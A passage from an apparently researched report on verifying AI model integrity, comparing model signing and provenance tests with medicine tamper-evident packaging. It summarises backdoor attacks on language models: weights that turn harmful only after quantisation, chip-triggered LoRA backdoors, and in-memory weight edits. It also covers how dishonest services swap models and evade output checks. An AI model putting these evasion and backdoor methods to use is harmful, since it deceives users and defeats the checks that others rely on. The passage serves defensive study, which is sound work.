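| Compression | No longer matches | Usually, with the same tool, settings and any sample data it used |
| Merging | No longer matches | Yes, if the parents and the recipe are public |
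| Fine-tuning all the weights | No longer matches | Only by trusting, repeating or proving the training |
| Adding a separate adapter | Still matches the base model | For the base model, but not for how someone trained the adapter |

A volunteer's claim to have compressed a model and done nothing else is one of the easier claims to check. A hub could repeat the compression and compare hashes, or it could compress models for its users.

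An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour and leaves the original weights alone. The most popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works on the large grids of numbers inside a model. Take a grid *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, *A* and *B* contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as *W*. Harbor's signature on *W* stays valid, and the adapter's author can sign *A* and *B* separately. If the author adds *BA* into *W* and publishes the result as a single model, this advantage disappears.

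Spoczynski and Melara suggest that a signer could re-measure only the weights that fine-tuning changed. That would help with adapters, but ordinary fine-tuning can change almost every weight. They also observe that no efficient method yet ties evidence about the original training data to derived models. A chain of hashes can connect the training data record to the derived model's record, but each training step remains an assertion unless someone proves it.

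The medicine systems can also detect duplicates, because the code on each pack works only once. Model hashes can't be used this way, because a thousand people can legitimately have identical copies of Harbor's files with the same hash. The record can identify a version of the model, but it can't show how many copies exist or who has them.

### Hidden behaviour in compressed models and adapters

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) shows how compressing a model can cause harm even when the person doing it is honest. Suppose a compression program rounds weights to the nearest tenth. The values 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can move a weight anywhere between them without changing the compressed model.

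The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move without rounding to a different value. They then train it to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range. The model passes its safety tests, but when someone compresses it, the weights round to the values that cause the bad behaviour.

Every signature and hash in this model's record could be correct, because the attacker did publish the parent and the volunteer compressed it without making any other change. Repeating the compression would produce the same harmful file, so somebody has to test the compressed model as well as its parent to find the problem.

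*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a newer attack triggered by the type of chip a model runs on. It uses two LoRA adapters to exploit small rounding differences between chips. One adapter makes the differences larger, and the other turns the pattern from a chosen type of chip into harmful behaviour. The modified model, based on Qwen3-4B, wrote code with exploitable flaws on the target platform and behaved normally elsewhere. An auditor who tested the same signed files on a different kind of chip could miss the attack, so a useful test record would include the hardware.

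Adapters are small and easy to share, so an operator may collect several from different authors. In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike describes its two-stage method for detecting LoRA models with backdoors before deployment. A signed record complements such tests by showing which adapters the operator combined and where each came from.

### Working out a model's parent without a record

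If a model has no record, or its record looks false, its weights can provide evidence of its origin. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay fairly close to its parent's.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The units in a model's layers have no natural order, and a program can shuffle them without changing the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, their units should line up no better than they would after a random shuffle. If they line up better than they do after each of 999 random shuffles, the chance of this happening between unrelated models is 1 in 1,000. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified every related pair.

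Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case, which first matches units that respond similarly to inputs. Unlike the first, it doesn't give an exact probability, but it still reliably found related models.

Other methods need only the model's answers, so they can work on a model behind an online service. Nikolic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, checked whether two models gave the same answers more often than unrelated models did. Across two collections totaling more than 600 models, they found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models they flagged as derived were derived.

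Those rates would produce many more false matches on a whole hub, where almost every model is unrelated to the one in question. Suppose 500 of the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned derive from Harbor's model, and a test finds 85% of descendants but wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models. It would find 425 descendants and wrongly flag about 3,270 other models, so only about one flagged model in nine would be a real descendant. An investigator would need a stricter second test before accusing anyone.

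Mapping the whole hub is harder still. Casper and colleagues write that it would take millions of comparisons with current methods, but comparing every possible pair would take about 5.4 trillion. A program could skip many pairs, such as models with very different structures, but it would then miss some real relationships. For instance, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, and the two may share no weights.

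Most methods also handle merged models poorly, because they look for a single parent. Casper and colleagues add that researchers still need better ways to measure how much each parent contributed and to deal with people who deliberately hide a model's origin. For now, these tests are most useful for checking a specific claim. If a volunteer says a file is a compressed copy of Harbor's model, a test can disprove this by showing that the weights are unrelated. But if the weights are related, the test can't show what else the volunteer changed.

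## Checking a model on arrival

A signature on Harbor's model protects only users who check it or whose software checks it for them. Researchers have tested how well people check medicine packages and cargo seals, and most people, including experts, did badly. A program can check a model's files far more reliably, but someone still has to turn the check on, specify whose signature to expect, and act when the check fails.

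### How often shoppers notice tampering

When the FDA proposed its capsule-sealing rule in 1994, it mentioned consumer research at Michigan State and Rutgers universities and asked for more. In *Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging* (1983), an early Michigan State study, Sneden showed 200 people 11 types of sealed package. Some packages were untouched, and his helpers had opened and repaired others. Participants could pick up the packages but not open them, and they rated how likely each was to have been tampered with.

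More than 75% of the answers were wrong or "don't know" for tampered packages, compared with about a third for untouched ones. For seven of the 11 package types, people's answers did not differ significantly between tampered and untouched packages. A metal cap with a breakaway ring did best, with 55% of people suspecting the tampered one and 17% the untouched one. A box with glued ends did worst, with more than 40% suspecting the untouched box and over half trusting the tampered one.

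Sneden had warned the participants that some packages might be altered, which probably made them more alert than ordinary shoppers. But the participants might have done better if they could have opened the packages, and none of the packages fully met the FDA's new rule.

In *An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, Iwaszkiewicz (1991) interviewed 96 people about three products with five tamper-evident features between them. For each feature, 48 people saw an untouched version and 48 saw one that he had altered at home with tools such as a craft knife, tape and glue. He pointed out the feature, asked whether someone had tampered with it and why they thought so, then let them open the package and asked again. The table counts a person as noticing only if they gave the right reason.

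| Feature | Method of tampering | Noticed before opening | Noticed after opening | False alarms after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink band | Slit it and taped it on the inside | 29% | 85% | 23% |
| Foil seal under the cap | Replaced it with kitchen foil | 25% | 48% | 6% |
| Plastic overwrap | Unfolded one end and reglued it | 38% | 52% | 25% |
| Blister pack | Cut around one plastic blister and reglued it | 2% | 2% | 13% |
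| Vacuum button | Opened the bottle and screwed the lid back on | 60% | 83% | 8% |

Although the raised vacuum button was in plain view, 40% of people missed it or gave the wrong reason. Nobody pointed out that the kitchen foil lacked the words "Safety Seal", much as the victims of the 1991 Sudafed poisonings had not noticed a missing blue band. People carefully examined the blister pack's foil backing, which the Sudafed poisoner had cut, but Iwaszkiewicz had gone through the plastic, and only one person in 48 noticed. Sneden's participants had rated blister packs the most tamper-resistant of seven types of packaging.

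Only about 10% of people relied on the printed instructions for the shrink band and foil seal, compared with 34% for the vacuum button, whose instructions were on the lid. The FDA later declined to require bolder type for such messages because it might distract from other warnings or discourage people from taking their medicine.

Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, since the participants spent about 19 minutes on average inspecting the three products, far longer than a shopper would. Iwaszkiewicz suggested having a machine do part of the checking. Each package would carry a magnetic strip that the shop's till demagnetised at purchase. If a poisoner bought a package and put it back on the shelf, the till would detect the demagnetised strip when the next customer tried to buy it.

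### Seals and professional inspectors

Professionals may do no better. At a 2006 conference on security seals, 71 tamper-detection experts examined consumer packages that a student had altered with simple methods. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that their results were statistically the same as random guessing.

The Los Alamos team also timed attacks on seals for cargo, warehouses and similar uses. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) covers 244 designs, nearly a fifth of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. To defeat a seal, an attacker had to remove it and reseal the container without being detected. One practised person with low-tech tools needed a median of 43 seconds, and the median attack took 12 minutes to devise. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added an average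 of 0.3 seconds to the attack.

About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a change in how people installed or inspected the seal. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never adopted such changes. Good inspection takes training, practice and samples of defeated seals, which many users were unwilling or unable to pay for.

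Some inspectors also report checks they never made, which the US Navy calls "gundecking". The team's anti-evidence seals can expose this. The seal displays a secret value if nobody has opened the container, and the inspector, who doesn't know the value in advance, has to report it. A company could do something similar with its servers by having each one hash the model together with a fresh random number, so that repeating an old result would give the wrong answer.

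A program that compares hashes doesn't need an inspector's training, because it detects a changed file whatever method the attacker used.

### The FDA's idea of a performance standard

The medicine rule doesn't require anyone to measure how often consumers notice tampering, and the FDA judged that Sudafed's packaging had complied with it.

In 1994 the FDA suggested adding a performance standard. Testers would measure how likely consumers were to recognise, within a set time, signs that a package had been tampered with. For products mainly for older people, the testers would recruit older people.

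Three commenters supported the idea and two opposed it. One supporter argued that the FDA's existing way of judging packages was not objective. The agency dropped the idea in 1998 because it considered the existing rule and guide adequate, wanted manufacturers to stay free to try new designs, and feared that measurable standards would lead to a "premature ranking" of technologies.

Iwaszkiewicz's results partly support that fear. He warned that his scores did not show which feature was best, because they depended on how he had tampered with each one. If he had restored the vacuum in the bottle, the button might have done as badly as the blister pack. But the FDA could have dealt with this by testing packages against several attacks instead of avoiding tests. It could have set a minimum score for each attack without ranking the features.

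### How many users verify models

Some publishers report how many of their models they sign. NVIDIA, for example, signs everything it adds to its catalogue. But nobody appears to have published a count of how many downloads users verify, and there is no reliable figure for the share of models on open hubs that carry a signature. Even in medicine, where the law requires suppliers to send the data, many US pharmacies were not checking it.

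The limited evidence on models suggests that checking is uncommon. Arif and colleagues write that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release, because they treat templates and configuration files as code that people will edit. *Sign Your Weights*, a July 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, describes companies that verify their other software but load multi-gigabyte models without checking a signature or hash. The post gives no counts, so it is some evidence that this happens but doesn't show how often.

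Users have several reasons to skip the check. First, they may have nothing to check against, because the developer's signature doesn't cover a volunteer's compressed copy. Repeating the compression and comparing the files may be inconclusive. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that the same process can produce different bytes on a different platform, and that the GGUF format has no field for recording the platform.

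Time is another reason for skipping checks. Spoczynski and Melara consider hashing on ordinary processors too slow to repeat at every stage of a model's life, but that is a weak reason to skip a single check on arrival.

Users may also think their own risk is too small to bother checking. *Tamper Evident Packaging* estimates that the probability of injury could fall to 1 in 6 million if consumers detected even half of the harmful packages. That implies a risk of about 1 in 3 million if they detected none, so an individual shopper gains little by looking. Someone who downloads a well-known model may reason the same way, although their check could also protect other users.

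### A procedure for organisations

CoSAI recommends verifying the signer first and then the files, immediately after download and ideally again just before loading. A company could turn this into a routine:

1. Pin an exact version. The start-up script should identify the release by the hash of its manifest, and never ask for "the latest". This also prevents an attacker from substituting an older release that still has a valid signature.
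2. Verify the signer. Staff should get the publisher's key or identity from somewhere other than the page that hosts the model.
3. Verify every file against the manifest, including the chat template and configuration. Any file that the manifest omits should count as a failure.
4. Refuse to load the model if a check fails.
5. Keep the manifest, the signature, the result and a list of the machines that received the model.
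6. Check internal copies again after each transfer and before each load.

Anyone who had pinned the first version of the "uncensored" models of November 2026 would have kept the clean chat template until they chose to update.

The last step matters because many companies copy models into their own storage. According to tianpan.co, the copying script typically verifies nothing, and every data scientist may have permission to overwrite the files. A company that checks the weights only at download won't detect an intruder who later replaces them in storage. The company should limit who can write to this storage and use its own key to sign the copies it has approved.

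A company that needs a compressed model can download the signed original, compress it and sign the result. If it uses a volunteer's copy instead, it should test the copy before recording its hash.

### Refusing to load or showing a warning

When a check fails, a program can refuse to load the model, or it can show a warning and continue. A warning leaves the decision to someone who wants the model to run and who may be tired of false alarms, like the European pharmacists who skipped scans. If a server restarts at night, there may be nobody to read the warning.

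Refusal is therefore the better default, but it can cause outages. If a publisher corrects a template and forgets to sign the new release, a company that updates automatically could find that none of its servers will start. It can avoid this by keeping the last verified version ready to run. The right response also depends on what went wrong:

| Result of the check | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
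| A file doesn't match the manifest | Damaged download or tampering | Refuse, download again, and report the mismatch even if the second copy passes |
| The signature is missing | The publisher never signed, or someone deleted it | Refuse on live servers, but allow testing on an isolated machine |
| The signer is not the expected one | New key or impostor | Refuse until the publisher confirms the change by another route |
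| The check cannot run | Software fault or missing key | Run the last verified version |

Staff will sometimes need to override a refusal. The company can require a second person's approval, record the reason and make the exception expire.

Public download tools can't yet reject every unsigned model without blocking many legitimate ones. They could start by rejecting unsigned releases from publishers that have signed their earlier ones. This would catch an attacker who deletes the signature.

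### How one alarm can protect other users

Suppose an attacker alters a model on a hub, and everyone who downloads it gets the same altered file. Each user has a probability *p* of verifying it, independently of the others, and the first to do so raises the alarm at once. The average number of other people the file reaches before then is

(1 − *p*) / *p*

If 1% of users verify the file, an average of 99 people (0.99 / 0.01) download it before the first alarm. If 10% verify, the average is 9, and if 0.1% verify, it is 999. These are averages, so an attack may reach more people. At 1%, there is an even chance of an alarm within the first 69 downloads, but a 5% chance that the file reaches at least 298 people first.

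The hub's response time can matter more than the share of users who verify. If 1% of users verify and people download the model 1,000 times a day, the first alarm comes after about two and a half hours on average. By then, about 99 people will have downloaded the file without checking it. If the hub takes another day to remove it, 990 more will do the same, for a total of 1,089. Doubling the share of users who verify to 2% would reduce that total by about 60, while removing the file within an hour of the alarm would reduce it by about 950.

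The 1% is only an illustration, and the calculation is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that the signature covers the altered file and that the attacker hasn't stolen the signing key. If either assumption is wrong, every user's check would succeed despite the tampering. The calculation also assumes that users report failures, but many would probably blame a bad connection and download the file again. A tool that offered to send the report for them would help.

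Now suppose the attacker gives 1,000 users a different altered file each. If 1% verify their files, 10 people protect themselves and 990 load a bad model. The 10 can publish the hashes of their files, but nobody else's file will match, so their reports protect other people only if the hub recognises a wider attack and stops serving the model.

The Tylenol poisoner of 1982 had to alter bottles one by one, so a shopper who inspected one bottle learned little about the next. A hub normally sends everyone the same file, so one careful user who checks it can warn all the others. But an attacker who controls the hub can choose who gets the altered file. If only careful users download `model.sig`, the attacker can send them the genuine model and everyone else the altered one. Download tools should therefore fetch the signature every time, even for users who don't plan to check it.

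### A detection test for model tools

The FDA's abandoned standard could be adapted for programs that download and run models. Testers would run each program with its default settings and measure how often the program and its user stop an altered model before it answers its first request.

The testers would recruit people who set up models at work and ask them to build a simple chatbot. They would not mention tampering until afterwards, since Sneden's and Iwaszkiewicz's participants knew to look for it. Some people would receive a genuine signed model, and others would receive a version with one of these changes:

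- a single altered weight
- a replaced chat template
- an added Python file
- a deleted signature
- a valid signature from a publisher with a similar name
- an older release with a valid signature

A program that checks every file against the manifest should catch the first three every time, so even one miss would be a defect. Catching the others depends more on the program's settings and on what its user does, so they need trials with people.

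False alarms should count too. Iwaszkiewicz adapted an index that the statistician W. J. Youden had devised for medical tests. If *D* is the share of altered items that people detect and *A* is the share of genuine items they accept, the score is

*J* = *D* + *A* − 1

A perfect program scores 1, and a program that blocks everything or accepts everything scores 0. The shrink band, after opening, scored 0.85 + 0.77 − 1, or about 0.6.

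Each attack needs its own score and pass mark, because a good average could hide a complete failure on one attack, like the blister pack's. If a program stops an attack in all 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of such attacks. Testers should also pay outsiders to invent new attacks each year. Otherwise developers might prepare only for the published ones, like the people who knew to check a blister pack's foil and missed the cut in its plastic.

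## Checking which model is running

A clinic can verify every file in Harbor's release and still get answers from an altered model, because the answers come from a copy in the computer's memory, not from the verified files on disk. If the clinic uses Harbor's model through an online service, it has no files to verify.

### Changes in memory and swaps behind a service

To run a model, a server copies the weights from disk into GPU memory. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) showed that a malicious Python library could change them there. The library used ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT, to edit a small model's weights while the program was preparing the model to answer questions. The model then gave a different answer to the same question, although the file on disk had not changed and its hash would still have matched.

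The edit required extra GPU operations. The researchers' employer, Stealthium, sells a monitoring program that can trace such operations to the Python code that started them. Detecting the changed weights themselves was still a research project.

An online service can swap models without any break-in. It might answer with a smaller or more compressed model and charge for the one it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing how they obtain it, in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They found 17 of these services, used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints (individual models on offer) from three of them.

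Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to prepared questions with those of known models. Three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support a claim about which model is running but can't prove it.

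A difference may also have an innocent cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault stopped the model from choosing the most likely next word and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

### How a processor reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment, the protected area that Atlas used to record training, can also show someone elsewhere which software a machine has loaded. This is called remote attestation.

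The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses attestation to decide which machines may decrypt a model. Suppose a hospital wants to run a confidential Harbor model on its own servers. The exchange would work like this:

1. Harbor encrypts the weights. It then signs a manifest that identifies them and lists the serving programs it approves, each by its measurement, a hash of the software. The custodian, who controls the decryption key, also signs.
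2. The hospital's processor loads the serving program into protected memory and measures it.
3. The program asks the custodian's key broker for the decryption key. The broker replies with a random challenge that works only once.
4. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement and a new public key that belongs to the program. If the manifest requires it, the GPU signs a report too.
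5. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the chips' keys, and that the measurement is on Harbor's list.
6. The broker encrypts the decryption key with the program's public key, so that only this program can read it.

The challenge prevents the hospital from reusing an old report. The public key prevents it from passing off another machine's report as its own, because the other machine would hold the matching private key.

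In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes a trial of the public demonstration. The broker released a key to the approved program and refused when he changed the measurement. But the demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, and that its 91 tests never verify a GPU's signature. The demonstration therefore tests the broker's rules but not the hardware's protection. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors.

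The standard requires the program to renew its permission regularly, and to stop and erase the key if it can't. However, a measurement records only what the processor loaded at the start. If an approved program later imports a malicious library, that library could edit the weights inside the protected memory without changing the original report. Siddique also warns that approving a program doesn't remove any function it has for exporting the weights.

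OPAQUE designed the standard to protect a model from its customer. A customer who wants to check a service also needs the report to include the hash of the weights and the key that encrypts the customer's own connection. Otherwise the service could show a report from a machine running the promised model and answer from another machine.

### The cost of protected memory

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one server with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced the speed of answering questions by about 1–3% on a well-configured system and by 30–40% on a badly configured one. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%.

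Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data passing between the chips. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a simplified test, protection made a program take 2.41 times as long when it sent 181 instructions separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one batch. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the protected machine.

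The protection also depends on the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the newer B100 encrypts both. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends encryption across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them, according to VentureBeat.

### Physical attacks and sealed chips

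Attestation relies on a secret key inside the processor, and someone with access to the machine may be able to extract it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000. Two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only with an older type of memory.

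The researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with these keys can also defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI work outside protected memory. A broker cannot recognise a false report signed with a stolen key. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE acknowledges this limit.

SC Media reported that Intel and AMD did not intend to issue fixes. The attack requires physical access, which makes it impractical for most outsiders, but the company that owns a rented server has that access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) likewise points out that protected memory is supposed to withstand an attacker with physical access.

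A sealed enclosure around the hardware could make such an attack harder or reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that disables the chip inside if someone breaks the enclosure open. The design resembles Johnston's anti-evidence seals. To stop an attack like TEE.fail, the enclosure would have to surround the main processor and its memory as well as the GPU.

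These enclosures are mostly still in development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated their feasibility as medium and estimated that they would take one to five years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident enclosure as future work. The company TamperSec is developing one, and Jonathan H posted a call for engineers to help design and prototype it. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still described enclosures as a proposed solution.

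How strong an enclosure must be depends on the attacker. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that protection for AI chips may have to withstand attacks by governments. Johnston's team defeated most cargo seals in minutes with simple tools, so an enclosure would need similar tests before anyone relied on it.

### Why honest machines give different answers

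A customer who has the genuine weights could ask a service a question, run the same question on their own machine and compare the answers. But even when both machines run the genuine weights, their answers often differ because of rounding, as also happens when a verifier repeats a training run. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 and 4 first gives 8, and adding 1,000 then gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

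Real computers keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such operations. Their order depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other customers' questions the server is processing. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, after which the rest of the answer may differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same program answered one question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next word. Most services also choose words partly at random.

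A checker therefore needs a threshold that allows for normal variation. If the threshold is too low, the checker will accuse honest services, and if it is too high, a dishonest service can hide a real change.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared large samples of answers instead of individual ones. For each question, they counted how many positions in two answers contained the same piece of text. If *k* is this count, their measure of the distance between a reference model *P* and a service *Q* is

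average *k* within *P* + average *k* within *Q* − 2 × average *k* between *P* and *Q*

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from one and an answer from the other also match at 12 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 6. (The paper also scales *k*, which this example leaves out.)

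Gao and colleagues set the threshold by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference model and recording the distance between them. In simulations, they chose the distance that these pairs exceeded 5% of the time. With 25 questions and 10 answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression and watermarking. It could rarely distinguish weights stored at 16 bits from the same weights at 32 bits.

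They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven failed, when fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. Some differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would, but the test can't distinguish a swapped model from an unusual setting. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, which discloses this connection, the company did not see the results before publication.

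A service could hide more easily by swapping only some answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, looked for individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. For each word, they calculated its surprisal, which is higher the less probable the word was. They then scored each reply as

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An honest service may use settings that make all its replies more surprising, so the method first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the replies with *z* above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues simulated audits of honest services with 16 to 19 combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the count that was exceeded only 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts. In one set of tests, a service failed if more than 7 of 200 replies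 had *z* above 3.

Mei and colleagues tested 16 combinations of substitute model and request type, with the substitute writing 10% of 200 replies. In 13 of these, their method caught at least 69% of the swaps. In the settings where they compared methods, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and another earlier test caught none. But when the substitute was one version of the previous Qwen release and wrote long replies, their method caught at most 7%, even with 25% of replies swapped. In 79–99% of audits, it also flagged an honest service that openly added its own instructions.

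Both methods need answers from a genuine copy of the model. For a closed model, an auditor can instead compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. It caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 cases without a substitution. Sixteen cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test with a 17% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also relies on a trusted reference service.

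These comparisons detect broad changes in how a model answers. A single altered fact, as in PoisonGPT, would probably escape them.

### Recomputing part of the work

A checker with the weights can also run the model over a finished answer and see whether the model could plausibly have produced each word. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the words at once.

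Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR goes further by removing most of the randomness. Many programs choose the next token (a word or part of a word) by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. If the service and the checker start their random-number generators from the same seed, they add the same numbers and should pick the same token, except when rounding decides a near-tie.

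Suppose the checker's totals are 5.31 for "river", 5.30 for "lake" and 3.10 for "bridge". If the service wrote "lake", the gap from the highest total is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. The gap for "bridge" is 2.21, so writing that word would be strong evidence of a different calculation. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines known to be running the model correctly.

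With false alarms at 1%, the method reliably detected a model compressed to 4 bits after about 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's temporary working data was compressed to 8 bits. For one model, it could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest comparison covered several types of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues had already left one honest program out of that comparison because its rounding differences were about as large as those from 8-bit compression. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore judge which differences users should accept.

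If a service doesn't share its seed, a checker can ask it to always choose the most likely token. But a dishonest service could use the genuine model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) requires the service to supply evidence from inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the service records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes these values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 differ, or if the finer digits differ too much.

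Honest runs on different machines produced at most 28 differences, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 and a different model at least 125. With a threshold of 38, the method made no errors in these tests. The margin was much narrower between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. A related method from Karvonen and colleagues, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

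A dishonest service can get around both methods by writing an answer with a cheap model, running the genuine model once over the finished text and submitting the correct internal values. The service could still save money this way, because running the genuine model over a finished answer costs much less than using it to write one, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the genuine model at all removes the saving.

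*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check answers from the untrusted computers it relied on. Checking the answers was up to 100 times as fast as generating them. The project could also check a random selection, reward honest operators and penalise those who failed, since nobody knew in advance which answers it would check.

A zero-knowledge proof requires no repeat calculation or threshold. The service commits to its weights by publishing a short value calculated from them, then proves that those weights produced the answer. The calculation uses exact arithmetic instead of ordinary rounding. Ong and colleagues note that converting a model to this form can reduce its quality. Harbor would also have to confirm that the commitment matches its weights. Proofs are far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step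 of a 13-billion-weight model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

| Check | What the checker needs | Cost | False alarms | Smallest change detected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of samples | Answers from a reference model | Less than $1 per audit | Set at 1% or 5% | Compression to 8 bits, or brief fine-tuning |
| Mei and colleagues' count of unlikely replies | The weights | Up to 16 cents and 2–8 minutes on a GPU | At most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints | A similar model writing 5–10% of replies, but not every similar model |
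| Token-DiFR | The weights, the seed and the method of choosing tokens | One run over each answer checked | Set at 1% | 8-bit compression of working data |
| TOPLOC | The weights and the service's records | One run over each answer checked | None in tests | A short hidden instruction |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment and the proof | Days per answer | Practically none | Any change to the committed weights |

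### Choosing a check

An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware should verify the files, restrict who can install libraries, and monitor the program that loads the weights. It can also test for changes in memory by running the same questions on a separate, trusted machine. If both machines use identical hardware and software that adds numbers in a fixed order, their answers should match exactly, so the organisation doesn't need a statistical threshold. It should choose questions that matter to its work and change them often.

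On rented hardware, the customer should require attestation before sending the decryption key or any private data. Attestation protects well against other customers and remote intruders, but less well against the owner of the building. A customer who has the weights can also run random Token-DiFR checks on another company's machine. These would help expose a false attestation report, but they can't stop the building's owner from reading the customer's data.

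Someone who buys answers from an open-weight model can use Token-DiFR if the service shares its seed, and Mei and colleagues' method if it doesn't. The test questions should look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest service may recognise them and run the advertised model only for those.

Users of a closed service never have the weights. They can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on answers can be unreliable against realistic attempts to hide a swap. To check whether the developer itself has changed the model, users can save a sample of answers and repeat the questions later. A difference would justify asking the developer for an explanation, but confirming that the model had changed would require attestation or an independent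 auditor with access to the weights.

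## Testing for changes made before a model was signed

If Harbor signed a model that already had a backdoor, the model's signature, history records and attestation reports will still pass a clinic's checks. To find the backdoor, somebody has to test the model itself, perhaps without knowing what to look for. Drug companies had the same problem in 2008, when a contaminated medicine passed its required tests.

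### Contaminated heparin

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals use it in heart surgery and kidney dialysis. More than half of the US supply came from pig intestines in China. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how small workshops processed the intestines, traders combined batches from several workshops, and manufacturers refined the result into the active ingredient.

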